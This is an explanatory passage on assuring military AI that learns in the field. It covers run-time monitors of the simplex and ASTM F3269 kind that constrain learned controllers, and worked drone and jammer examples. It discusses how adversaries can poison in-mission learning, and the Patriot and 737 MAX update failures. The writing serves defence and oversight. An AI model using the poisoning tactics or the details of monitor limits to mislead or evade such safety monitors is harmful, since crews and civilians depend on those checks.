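Suppose engineers have recordings of 60 radar modes. They train the system on 59 and let it learn the last one from a single observation. Then they check whether it recognises that mode the next time and still recognises the other 59. They repeat this with each mode held out in turn. Each trial is a whole episode of learning, so the exercise yields only 60 trials. By the earlier formula, 60 trials without a failure rule out a failure rate above about 5%, which is weak evidence for equipment that protects a crew.

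The order in which new modes arrive may also matter, because learning each one changes the model that learns the next. Three new modes out of 60 can arrive in 60 × 59 × 58 = 205,320 different sequences. A simulator that needs one second per sequence would take about 57 hours to run them all, which is feasible before a system enters service.

Recordings aren't enough for these tests because a recorded radar doesn't react to jamming. Haigh calls for automated closed-loop testing at several levels of detail, in which the simulated enemy responds to what the system does. A coarse simulation could run most of the 205,320 sequences, and a detailed one could check a sample. In *Assuring Cognitive EW Systems*, Haigh adds requirements for the system itself, including data collection, transparency and rules for working with older equipment. Without a log of what the system observed and how its parameters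 changed, investigators could not reconstruct how it learned something wrong.

The proposal is sound within limits, and testers of online learning have few alternatives. But evidence about a learning process only shows its usual results. Suppose 99% of learning episodes end in an acceptable model, and the episodes are independent. A system that learns 20 times in a flight then has an 18% chance of at least one bad result. Across 20 such aircraft, the chance of at least one bad result is 98%.

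A learning process that works as designed can also fail on unusual data. The hidden modes in the test came from a library of known signals, but armed forces keep some radar modes secret until a war, and those may resemble nothing in the library. An enemy can also mislead the system deliberately. For example, a radar crew could switch off its radar for a few seconds whenever the aircraft tries a particular jamming technique. The system would record each shutdown as a success and come to prefer that technique. Once the crew had a missile ready, it would leave the radar on. The learning process would be working correctly on false evidence, as with the poisoned training data described earlier, but no technician would have a chance to screen the data.

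Haigh thinks people are too quick to say they will never let AI make decisions in the field, and points to the Kalman filter. This standard algorithm estimates quantities such as an aircraft's position from noisy measurements. It revises its estimates with every measurement, and nobody asks for a new approval each time. This is a fair argument against banning all adaptation. But engineers know what each number in a Kalman filter represents and can often calculate how far its estimates may be wrong. The closer they can come to doing the same for a learning component, the more they can rely on evidence about how it learns. For less transparent components, they have to limit the damage that learning something wrong can do.

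### Keeping the learning inside limits

The simplest limit is to prevent learning from changing some functions. For the jammer, ordinary code between the learned part and the transmitter could block any transmission that uses a distress frequency, a friendly radio channel or too much power, whatever the learned part outputs. This works well because the code can read the frequency and power directly.

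NASA used a similar separation when it let a neural network learn in flight on a modified F-15 in 2006. The network adjusted the flight controls to compensate for simulated damage. According to Bosworth, who worked on the project, the learning algorithm ran on its own processor, while the main control laws ran on a quadruple-redundant system with software of a stricter class. A limiter restricted the corrections that the algorithm could send to the main system. Engineers could also set how fast the network learned and how large its weights could grow.

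Limits on the parameters themselves are harder to choose. In the toy truck recogniser described earlier, retraining raised two weights by 0.4 each, which let it recognise the striped truck but also made it mistake the white van for a military vehicle. No single cap on how far each weight could rise would have corrected the first error without causing the second. The striped truck scored 0.4 and needed more than 1, so the two weights had to rise by more than 0.6 between them, which requires a cap above 0.3. The van scored 0.8 and used only the outline weight, so keeping its score from passing 1 requires a cap of 0.2 or less.

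Separate caps would work. If the outline weight may rise by 0.15 and the stripe weight by 0.5, the truck can reach 1.05 while the van stays at 0.95. But someone can choose those caps only because each of the three weights has a plain meaning. Haigh's design makes the problem more manageable because it freezes everything except a small final stage, which leaves far fewer weights to cap. Capping the speed of learning weakens the effect of a single deceptive signal, but it also weakens that of a single genuine signal, and the system may be destroyed before it receives another genuine one.

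Another option is to learn in the background. The aircraft carries two copies of the model, and the active one stays fixed while the other learns. Before the copies change places, the on-board computer runs the new one on stored signals with known answers and rejects it if it has become worse. This is a small, automatic form of the comparison between old and new versions after an ordinary update. It can detect forgetting, but it can't confirm that the model has learned the new signal correctly, because nobody on board knows the right answer for that signal. The check also takes time. If it needs 20 seconds and the threat is lethal within 60, the system gets two or three attempts at most.

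Automatic rollback returns the system to the approved parameters when something goes wrong, which prevents further mistakes but doesn't undo a shot already fired. The system must be able to detect the trigger by itself, for example when the learned copy mislabels a friendly radar whose identity is certain. The aircraft could also return to the approved parameters after every flight, which would stop the copies in a fleet from diverging. Engineers could then study what the system learned in flight and put the useful changes into the next tested version.

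### The simplex design and its aviation standard

A run-time monitor limits what a learned component can do without limiting what it learns. The best-known design, called simplex, has three parts: a high-performance controller that engineers can't fully verify, a simple controller that they can, and a monitor that switches control between them. Simplex suits a system that keeps changing. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while a system was running.

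*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the monitor's purpose as constraining the learned controller's authority, so that the controller operates only while the conditions for safety hold. This doesn't make the controller trustworthy. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) makes the stronger claim that the learned part may still contain surprises but these can't affect safety. That claim is true only of dangers for which someone has written a limit.

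Aviation has a published standard for this design, ASTM F3269. The current edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which offers run-time assurance as an alternative to proving the complex part safe at the design stage. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain the draft of that edition, which several of them helped to write. Its main requirements are these:

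- An input manager checks sensor data before the monitor relies on them.
- The monitor, the switch and the fallback, which the standard calls a recovery function, must meet the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. If a failure could be catastrophic, they need level A.
- At every point where the complex function may operate, there must be a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the complex function may not operate there.

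Much of the restriction comes from the last rule, on coverage. A drone that can't measure its height above the ground in fog has no monitor for low flight in fog, so its learned controller can't be used in those conditions.

One stated aim of the revision is to let manufacturers upgrade the complex function after the first certification with minimal recertification. One of its examples, from an FAA specialist, is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, the recovery function takes over, and the pilot can override both. This worked example does not constitute approval of any such autopilot.

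### One decision cycle

In an example with invented numbers, a drone that must stay at least 100 metres above the ground is diving at 40 metres a second. A learned controller proposes a new command every tenth of a second.

1. The learned controller proposes to continue the dive.
2. The input manager compares the radar altimeter with a second sensor. They agree on a height of 183 metres.
3. The monitor works out where the drone would be if it accepted the command for one more cycle. At 40 metres a second, the drone would fall 4 metres, to 179.
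4. The monitor compares this with the lowest height at which it can safely wait. The fallback needs half a second to take effect, which costs 20 metres. Pulling out at 20 metres per second squared costs another 40² / (2 × 20) = 40 metres. With a 20-metre margin, the drone must begin its recovery at 180 metres or higher.
5. Because 179 is less than 180, the monitor rejects the command, and the switch hands control to the fallback, which levels the wings and climbs. The drone bottoms out at about 123 metres.
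6. The monitor returns control only after the drone has stayed above 250 metres for five seconds. Without this gap, control could pass back and forth several times a second.

The calculation does not involve the learned controller, so it stays valid even if the controller has learned something new since the last cycle. It does depend on the drone's weight, engine and control surfaces. If the drone is heavier than the engineers assumed, it may not be able to pull out in 40 metres.

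*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that a simplex monitor switches to a backup, while another kind of monitor, an "active set invariance filter", changes the controller's command gradually and only as far as safety requires. In the example, the filter would start flattening the dive earlier and let the drone continue towards its destination. This disturbs the mission less, but the filter needs a more detailed model of how the drone moves.

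The threshold is a compromise in either design. The monitor has to intervene early enough for the fallback to save the aircraft, but not so early that it keeps interrupting useful manoeuvres and crews want to turn it off.

### What trials have found

The monitor with the strongest record watches human pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground, for example because the pilot has lost consciousness. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and estimates that it can prevent 98% of such crashes, which account for three quarters of F-16 deaths. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved. Both organisations have an interest in the system's success, but the saves are real events in service. They show that a monitor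 can prevent a crash without modelling why the pilot, or a learned controller, is flying towards the ground.

The closest military trial to learning during a mission used the X-62A, an aircraft flown by AI agents. The monitoring system that can disengage the agents checks more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. That system dates from the late 1990s, and engineers left its core unchanged in 2022 when they upgraded the aircraft to run machine-learning models. In later dogfights, the aircraft never broke human norms for safe flight, according to a DARPA video that Breaking Defense (2024) describes. But the agents had learned in simulation, so these flights tested the monitoring system with different versions of the agents, not with agents that learned in flight.

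NASA's F-15 learned in flight, with mixed results. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes's *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* describes a test that simulated a frozen stabilator, one of the movable surfaces at the tail. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, summarises the earlier flights. The neural network showed potential to improve performance when the simulated damage made the aircraft unstable, but it gave little or no help with failed control surfaces. It was also prone to pilot-induced oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections keep making the aircraft's swings worse. The limits on the network evidently didn't prevent these oscillations, which arose because the pilot and the network were each adapting to the other.

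Public results of this quality don't seem to exist for a jammer that learns in combat or a weapon that learns which targets to attack.

### Why a lawful target is hard to bound

The drone's monitor had a number to check, a sensor to measure it, physics to predict it and a safe action to fall back on. A monitor for choosing lawful targets would have much less of this. No sensor measures whether a building is civilian. A school may become a military objective while soldiers fire from it and stop being one after they leave, even though it may look the same to a drone. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the legal definitions of combatants and military objectives require judgements about context and values that no formula can fully replace.

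A monitor that checked the choice of target would need its own way to recognise targets, probably another trained model, and both models might make the same mistake about a striped ambulance. The monitor could instead watch for conditions outside those tested. But Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) caution in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* that the edge of a system's intended conditions can be hard to detect.

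Engineers can still set limits that make an unlawful attack less likely. Ordinary code can enforce a map boundary, a time limit, a maximum number of shots and a minimum target speed. A minimum speed above that of any airliner is a useful limit for a ship's defensive gun, because speed is measurable and few civilian objects approach that fast. These limits work best against things that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships, and help least with people, who can surrender or be wounded within a second.

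In electronic warfare, the harm a learned label can cause depends on how the system uses it. Suppose a receiver learns during a flight to label an unfamiliar signal "hostile radar". If the system uses the label only to choose a jamming technique, fixed limits on frequency and power contain most of the harm. If it uses the label to direct a missile at the transmitter, what it learned has determined the target. An approval should therefore specify which actions each learned output may trigger.

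### Whether to forbid learning after activation

The ICRC argues that because an autonomous weapon chooses its targets after a person activates it, the commander has to judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful. If the weapon then changes how it works, that judgment applies only to the earlier version. The ICRC concludes that weapons whose functioning can change in unforeseen ways after an attack begins would likely be indiscriminate by nature, and existing law already prohibits indiscriminate weapons.

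A proposed treaty would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, as the ICRC recommended in 2021, and also those that target people. The proposed ban doesn't mention learning, so a weapon that could learn only within very narrow bounds might escape it. But in a joint appeal in 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president gave control by machine-learning algorithms as an example of what states should prohibit, according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Read literally, their example would also cover frozen models.

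France sets a different limit. In *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021), the Comité d'éthique de la défense, which advises the defence minister on ethics, rejects the use, manufacture and export of lethal weapons that can change their own operating rules beyond their original framework and act without a commander's assessment of the situation. ActuIA reported that the ministry has condemned such weapons in similar terms. But the committee accepts lethal systems with some autonomy under human command, and it doesn't forbid them to learn during a mission. It wants the armed forces to define the conditions for such learning, and notes that good practice favours doing it later, when people can control the data and the changes. It also says commanders must explicitly approve any new framework of use, however urgent the situation.

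The French position is easier to apply than the ICRC's because a commander can write the framework down, but it is only as strict as what the commander writes. A framework of "any radar in this valley" would allow a great deal of learning. The French Army's *Armes autonomes et combats à haute intensité* (2022) is more cautious. In a passage on weapons that become uncontrollable, it describes unsupervised learning that adapts to an adversary's reactions as risky.

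The main counterargument is that some learning may prevent errors. The committee expects autonomy in identification to make strikes more precise, and the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2025) lists better distinction between combatants and non-combatants among AI's potential benefits. Neither document includes measurements, and both cover AI or autonomy in general, not learning after activation. The case for such learning is still plausible, because a recognition system that cannot learn during a mission may keep mistaking an unfamiliar type of ambulance for a military truck all day.

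One design would keep much of that benefit while answering part of the objection. The weapon carries the frozen, approved model and a copy that learns, and it may attack only if both identify a target. Learning can then only remove targets, so the weapon can't attack anything that the approved version wouldn't have attacked in the same situation. The commander's advance judgement about the approved version still covers every possible strike. However, an enemy could exploit this design by training the learning copy to classify real targets as harmless. A drone hunting supply vehicles would then miss some trucks, but a gun defending a ship might not fire at an incoming missile, which could kill the crew.

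## How an update misleads operators who know the old version

A bad update can be more dangerous for operators who know the system well than for beginners, because experienced operators keep using the new version as if it were the old one. Suppose an operator has learned over four months that the approved truck recogniser rarely gets an ambulance wrong but often misses striped trucks. She therefore accepts its ambulance labels at a glance and searches the roads for striped trucks herself. One night, a unit in a hurry loads the candidate that failed its pass marks in the worked comparison. This version finds more striped trucks but gets 24 of 200 medical vehicles wrong instead of 4. The screen looks the same in the morning, so she keeps both habits, although both are now out of date.

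### How operators learn when to check

Researchers call this knowledge a mental model, a person's working idea of what a system does and where it tends to fail. Operators build one from training, from colleagues and from cases in which they found out whether the system was right. They need it because they can't check everything. If the drone reports four objects a minute and a careful check takes 20 seconds, checking one minute's reports would take 80 seconds. The operator therefore has to choose which reports to check, and she does so based on what the old version got wrong.

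A wrong mental model can lead to two opposite errors, which Larwood and colleagues call misuse and disuse. Their example is an AI that advises air traffic controllers on the order of landings. If its advice is often too hard to understand in time, a controller may follow it anyway (misuse) or stop paying attention to it (disuse). An update, which their analysis doesn't cover, can cause both errors at once. The drone operator now trusts the recogniser's labels for medical vehicles too much and wastes time looking for striped trucks that it would have found.

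Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns in the advice they accept. After an update, an unchanged pattern might be the warning sign. If the recogniser now makes errors on different vehicles but operators still check the same ones as before, they probably haven't adjusted.

Experience eventually corrects an operator's wrong mental model, but it may take too long. The new version mislabels 12% of medical vehicles. If the operator sees ten of them in a fortnight, there is a 28% chance that the system labels all ten correctly. She can learn from an error only if somebody finds out what the vehicle really was, which is harder after a strike has destroyed it.

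### The 2019 experiments on updates

Research on this problem largely began with Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. They built a game in which paid online workers inspected objects on an imaginary assembly line with an AI's help. For each object, the player could accept the AI's answer or inspect the object personally. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and inspecting the object personally earned nothing. Players saw the result of each decision, so they could learn which kinds of object the AI got wrong.

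Partway through the study, the researchers replaced the AI with a more accurate one. When the new AI avoided errors on objects that players had learned to trust the old one with, the player and AI did better as a team. When it made new errors on those objects, the team did worse, even though the new AI was more accurate.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 80 green objects and 20 red ones. The old AI is right about every green object and wrong about every red one, so it is 80% accurate. The new AI is right about every red object but wrong about ten small green ones, so it is 90% accurate.

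| How the player decides | Earnings with the old AI | Earnings with the new AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 0 cents | 200 cents |
| Accepts answers about green objects only | 320 cents | 120 cents |
| Knows exactly which objects the AI gets wrong | 320 cents | 360 cents |

A player who has learned nothing gains from this update, but one who still relies on what they learned about the old AI's weakness loses almost two thirds of their earnings. Telling this second player that the AI is now 90% accurate would help a little, since it might persuade them to accept every answer and earn 200 cents, but telling them that it fails on small green objects would help much more.

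If the ten errors followed no visible pattern among the green objects, nobody could write such a useful notice. The player would do best to accept everything and earn 200 cents, less than an experienced player earned with the old AI. In a companion paper, *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal and colleagues found that teams did better when the AI's errors followed a simple and consistent rule. A programme choosing between two candidates with similar scores could therefore prefer the one whose errors are easier to describe.

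The game differed greatly from combat. The players were not soldiers, the objects had a few obvious features, and feedback came immediately. Drone operators get less feedback, so they may know the old version less well, but they will also be slower to notice that their knowledge has become wrong. The experiments are good evidence that a more accurate model can make a team perform worse, but they don't show how often this would happen with a fielded system.

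### A score for how well an update fits old habits

Bansal and colleagues also proposed a compatibility score. It takes the cases that the old version got right and measures the share that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = cases both versions got right / cases the old version got right

In the recogniser example, the old version was right about 9,400 images, and the new version was also right about 9,250 of them. The score is 9,250 / 9,400, or 98.4%, and the other 1.6% are the 150 negative flips.

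This score is less reassuring than it sounds, because two accurate versions can hardly score much lower. With overall accuracies of 94% and 96%, the lowest possible score is 95.7%, which would happen if all the new version's errors were on images that the old one got right. Like average accuracy, the score also hides what happens in small groups. For medical vehicles alone it is 174 / 196, or 88.8%, so a test body should calculate it for each critical group as well. Ideally, the test body would also find out which labels operators accept without checking, because a negative flip does the most damage there.

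Developers can train a new version to be more compatible with the old one. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty to the usual training error for mistakes on cases that the old version got right. The developer chooses how much weight the penalty has. A weight of zero gives ordinary retraining, and a larger weight makes the new version keep more of the old one's correct answers but usually makes it somewhat less accurate overall. In tests on data about repeat offending, deaths in hospital and credit risk, they found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates.

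In war, this approach can protect correct answers that hardly matter any more. If the old recogniser was right about plain green trucks and the enemy no longer has any, preserving those answers reduces accuracy elsewhere for little benefit. The developer should apply the penalty only to cases that operators still meet.

*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by fitting the update to each user's experience. The researchers compared eight ways of doing this with the general method. Choosing the best one for each user improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 12.7% on average, but the results varied by about 17 points either way, and some of the eight made the trade-off worse on average. Even if personalisation worked reliably, it would be a poor fit for a military fleet, because it would bring back the problem of diverging copies.

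### Whether telling people about a change helps

Research only partly supports the idea that a notice would solve the problem. People may take a general announcement as a reason to trust the system more with everything. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) found that people's trust depended on both the accuracy they were told about and the accuracy they saw. If a unit announces that its recogniser's accuracy has improved from 94% to 96%, operators may check ambulances even less, although the new version is worse at recognising them.

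More specific information works better. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave people short descriptions of how an AI performed on particular kinds of case. The 225 participants worked on fake reviews, satellite images and bird photographs. The descriptions could make the combined decisions more accurate, because people spotted more of the AI's failures and relied on it more where it was strong. However, the study described only one version of the AI, so participants had no habits from an earlier version to unlearn. The benefit could be smaller for operators with months of experience.

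Understanding a system better doesn't always improve results. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) reviews an earlier experiment in which people worked with a robot on urban search and rescue. Structured exercises improved people's understanding of the robot, but the team did not necessarily perform better. People may know that a system has changed but lack the time or means to act on it.

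Maathuis and Cools also built a computer model of a human and an AI learning from each other while planning a strike. Over a simulated hour, it tracks quantities such as trust, workload and the authority people give the AI. For the first 30 minutes, the human's expertise and the AI's competence both rose. Trust then collapsed faster than the simulated oversight could reduce the AI's authority, and the balance of military advantage against civilian harm was acceptable for only 44% of the hour. No people took part, and the outcome depends on the starting values and equations the researchers chose. The simulation is still useful for planning an experiment because it suggests that operators might overreact to a change as well as ignore it.

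None of these studies tested whether a notice about an updated model repairs military operators' judgement, and no public study seems to have done so. The closest work that Maathuis and Cools cite examined soldiers' views on clearing routes and supported two-way communication between soldiers and machines. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could let soldiers learn one version of a recogniser for a few weeks, replace it, tell a random half exactly what had changed and compare the two groups' errors. Until somebody does this, accident investigations are the best evidence from real operators. The two most useful investigations concern the Patriot missile system and the Boeing 737 MAX, which both used conventional software rather than self-learning systems.

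### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire at the missile. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a timing error made the battery search for it in the wrong part of the sky.

After the Patriot's radar detected an object, the computer predicted the area where it should appear next, called the range gate. When tracking, the system ignored anything outside this area. To make the prediction, the computer needed the object's speed and the exact time of the last detection. Its clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, which the software had to convert into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut off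 the digits that didn't fit.

While the system ran, the error grew by roughly one ten-millionth of a second with each clock tick. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, it had reached about a third of a second.

| Hours running | Timing error in seconds | Approximate shift of the range gate in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
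| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Once the system had run for about 20 hours, it could not track the target, which would be outside the range gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours.

Engineers designed the Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles, and they expected it to move often and operate for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf War, batteries stayed in place and ran for long periods to defend fixed sites against Scuds, which flew more than twice as fast as the original targets. The Army modified the software six times during the conflict to adapt the system to these conditions.

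Robert Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, traced the failure partly to one of these modifications. Programmers had added a more accurate conversion of clock time, but not everywhere it was needed. When the software subtracted a time converted the old way from one converted the new way, the errors no longer cancelled. GAO doesn't describe this step. If Skeel is right, a partial improvement made the system worse, and retraining carries the same risk.

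The Army learned of the problem in time to warn people. Israeli crews had attached data recorders to their Patriots, although American commanders had decided against this for fear that the recorders might shut the system down. On 11 February, the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Officials there also knew that the system would lose a Scud at a shift of 50%. The shift grew in proportion to time, so they could have calculated that it would reach 50% after 20 hours (8 × 50 / 20). They didn't, because they thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other crews would not run their systems long enough for tracking to fail.

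Officials released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February, they sent users a message warning that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way. They did not say how long was "very long". A crew that had been running its system for 30 hours could reasonably have thought the warning did not apply to them.

Crews could have prevented the error by restarting the computer every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Over 100 hours, restarting every eight hours would have meant 12 restarts and at most 18 minutes out of action. Even that is a risk for a battery awaiting missiles, but each software installation took the system out of action for at least an hour or two. The Dhahran battery's long run must have begun on about the day that officials sent the message. If the crew had promptly received an instruction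 to restart every eight hours, the system would probably have been able to track the Scud, though it might still have failed to destroy it.

The corrected software arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials said the delay came from the difficulty of arranging air and ground transport in wartime. Electronic delivery would be faster today, but a crew may still be afraid to take its system out of action to install an update. Officials who send a fix also need to tell crews how to operate safely until it arrives.

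### The 737 MAX and the system its pilots didn't know about

The Boeing 737 MAX was a new variant of an aircraft that thousands of pilots already flew, so for them it was much like an update. Boeing had fitted larger engines further forward and higher, which tended to push the nose up further in some manoeuvres. It added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a large surface at the tail. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that the aim was to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. Boeing therefore added MCAS partly so that pilots' existing habits would still work.

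During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser. The first design could move it by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet. In March 2016, after test flights showed poor handling near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing allowed MCAS to act at low speed as well and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. MCAS could also activate repeatedly, and it relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

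*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes why pilots did not know about this. On the morning of 30 March 2016, Boeing's senior managers for the MAX approved the redesign. A few hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual and the training material. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not determine whether the chief technical pilot knew about it.

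Training costs gave Boeing a reason to play down the change. One of the programme's main goals was to let pilots of the older 737 switch to the MAX without simulator training. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also adjusts the stabiliser.

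Boeing disputes that it hid MCAS. It told the committee that its employees had repeatedly disclosed the system to regulators and customers and had called it new, and that FAA staff had seen the expanded version in test flights. Its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, testified that the company wanted to give pilots the information they needed to fly, without unnecessary details. Boeing's account has some support, since in 2014 it showed Southwest Airlines a 75-page presentation with two slides on MCAS. But the information given to the airline did not reach its pilots.

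Muilenburg's argument fails for MCAS because a fault in the system required pilots to act quickly, though it is reasonable as a general principle, since a manual that explained every line of software would be useless in an emergency. In a Boeing simulator in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, compared with a more typical time of about four seconds, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA, airlines or pilots.

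On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew fought it until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators pointed out that a crew who had never heard of MCAS might mistake its action for that of Speed Trim, a system pilots knew from the older 737, even though MCAS moves the stabiliser faster.

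The first notices after the crash still did not mention MCAS. Boeing issued a bulletin on 6 November, and the next day the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots to follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing sent a message describing MCAS to all airlines flying the 737 on 10 November, 12 days after the crash. In January 2019, it still maintained that leaving MCAS out of the training manuals had been justified.

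On 10 March 2019, four months after these notices, MCAS activated on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 because of another faulty sensor reading. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) compared both accident flights with an earlier Lion Air flight that had landed safely despite the same problem. Each crew responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope with all the alarms that a faulty sensor could set off at once. A notice that gives the right procedure is much less useful if pilots can't tell which of several alarms to deal with first.

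### What regulators concluded about the MAX

The FAA commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing had not updated some certification documents as MCAS evolved, and had not properly reviewed its assumptions about how pilots would respond. The reviewers asked whether poor communication had helped MCAS change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system" without anyone addressing the consequences.

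Removing MCAS from the draft manual also meant that the FAA board that judged how much training pilots needed was not fully aware of the system, so it could not assess the training properly. The reviewers warned that if manuals leave out a system that normally works without pilot input, pilots may fail to recognise a malfunction or may not know how to respond. They recommended a documented process for deciding what goes into each manual, and wanted designers to remove hazards where possible instead of relying mainly on pilots to deal with them.

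A better notice would not have made the original design acceptable, because the technical faults also needed correcting. The FAA (2021) began its list of safety issues with two of them, the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands.

An unfinished FAA review after the Lion Air crash found gaps in the information Boeing supplied but no breach of the rules. The committee took this as evidence that the rules were inadequate. Similarly, a producer updating a military system could meet every written testing requirement and still leave operators with the wrong idea of what the system does.

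A pilot who had learned about MCAS on the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker would have had the wrong expectations of the system of the same name on the 737 MAX. The tanker's version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and let pilots switch it off by pulling back on the stick. On the MAX, pilots had to carry out a separate procedure to switch it off.

### Four ways a notice can fail

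The two cases involve four failures, and each needs a different remedy. The same failures could easily occur when a unit retrains its drone recogniser overnight.

| Failure | In the investigations | With the recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | Pilots flew the MAX without being told about MCAS | Technicians load the new file and the morning crew sees the usual screen |
| A vague notice | Patriot crews received no figure for "very long run times" | The crew reads that "some vehicle types may be affected" |
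| A late notice | Boeing sent its message about MCAS to all 737 airlines only after the first crash | The warning about ambulances arrives after the first flight |
| A notice that doesn't change what operators do | Patriot crews received a warning, but the Dhahran battery kept running | The crew knows about the ambulances but still has only five seconds to confirm each target |

A unit can prevent the first failure by blocking a new version from starting until someone has acknowledged the change. This doesn't prevent the second failure, a vague notice, because operators can acknowledge a notice without learning anything useful from it. Someone has to turn the test results into a condition that operators can recognise and an action they can take. For the recogniser, the notice might tell operators to check the roof and sides of any vehicle with stripes before accepting the label "military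 truck".

Operators need to hear about a fault as soon as it is known, because the fix may take longer. The Patriot office knew about the shifting range gate on 11 February but warned crews ten days later, when the corrected software was already on its way. Before anyone had written new code, it could have told them to restart their systems. A unit that learns of a new weakness in its recogniser can likewise tell operators to stop relying on the affected labels while technicians prepare the next version.

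The last failure is the hardest to detect from an office, because the records show that someone sent a clear message on time and operators read it. The only way to find it is to watch operators work. If the crew has five seconds to confirm each target and the extra check takes 20, rewriting the message won't help. The unit has to slow the drone down, assign a second person or stop using the drone near medical vehicles.

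## Briefing and retraining operators before the next use

Operators shouldn't use a cleared update on a mission until they know what to do differently. They learn this from a change notice, which describes how the update changes the system's behaviour and their own tasks, and usually from some practice. Difference training limits this practice to what has changed. A full course would mostly repeat what operators already know from months of using the old version, and they might miss the one new fact they need.

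### From clearance to the first mission

| Step | Who owns it | When it is complete |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the change notice | The programme office, using the test results and the producer's information | The test body agrees that the notice matches the results |
| 2. Choose the level of training | The programme office proposes and the test body confirms | The notice states the level |
| 3. Deliver the notice, the training material and the locked update | The programme office sends them and the commander confirms receipt | Every operator due to fly has them |
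| 4. Check understanding | The unit's instructors | Each operator passes a short test on the new version |
| 5. Enable the new version | The commander | The drone shows the new version's name to an operator who has passed |

Loading the new version and enabling it should be separate steps. Technicians can copy the file onto the drone days early while the old version keeps running. A lock-out then stops the new version from starting until the commander has enabled it and the person logging in is on the list of those who passed. Anyone else, such as a night-shift operator who was asleep during the briefing, gets the old version.

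A lock-out can also do harm, for example if the only operator awake during an attack hasn't taken the test. It should therefore always leave the unit some use of the drone. If the test body has withdrawn the old version as unsafe, the drone can still show video without labels. The commander may also need an override, and the system should record each use of it.

These steps need not take long. With four laptops, a unit can give 40 operators 20 minutes of practice each in 200 minutes. A unit that retrains its own recogniser overnight has a different problem, because the technicians who made the change may also write the notice. Someone who didn't train the model should at least read the test results and ask what an operator would get wrong.

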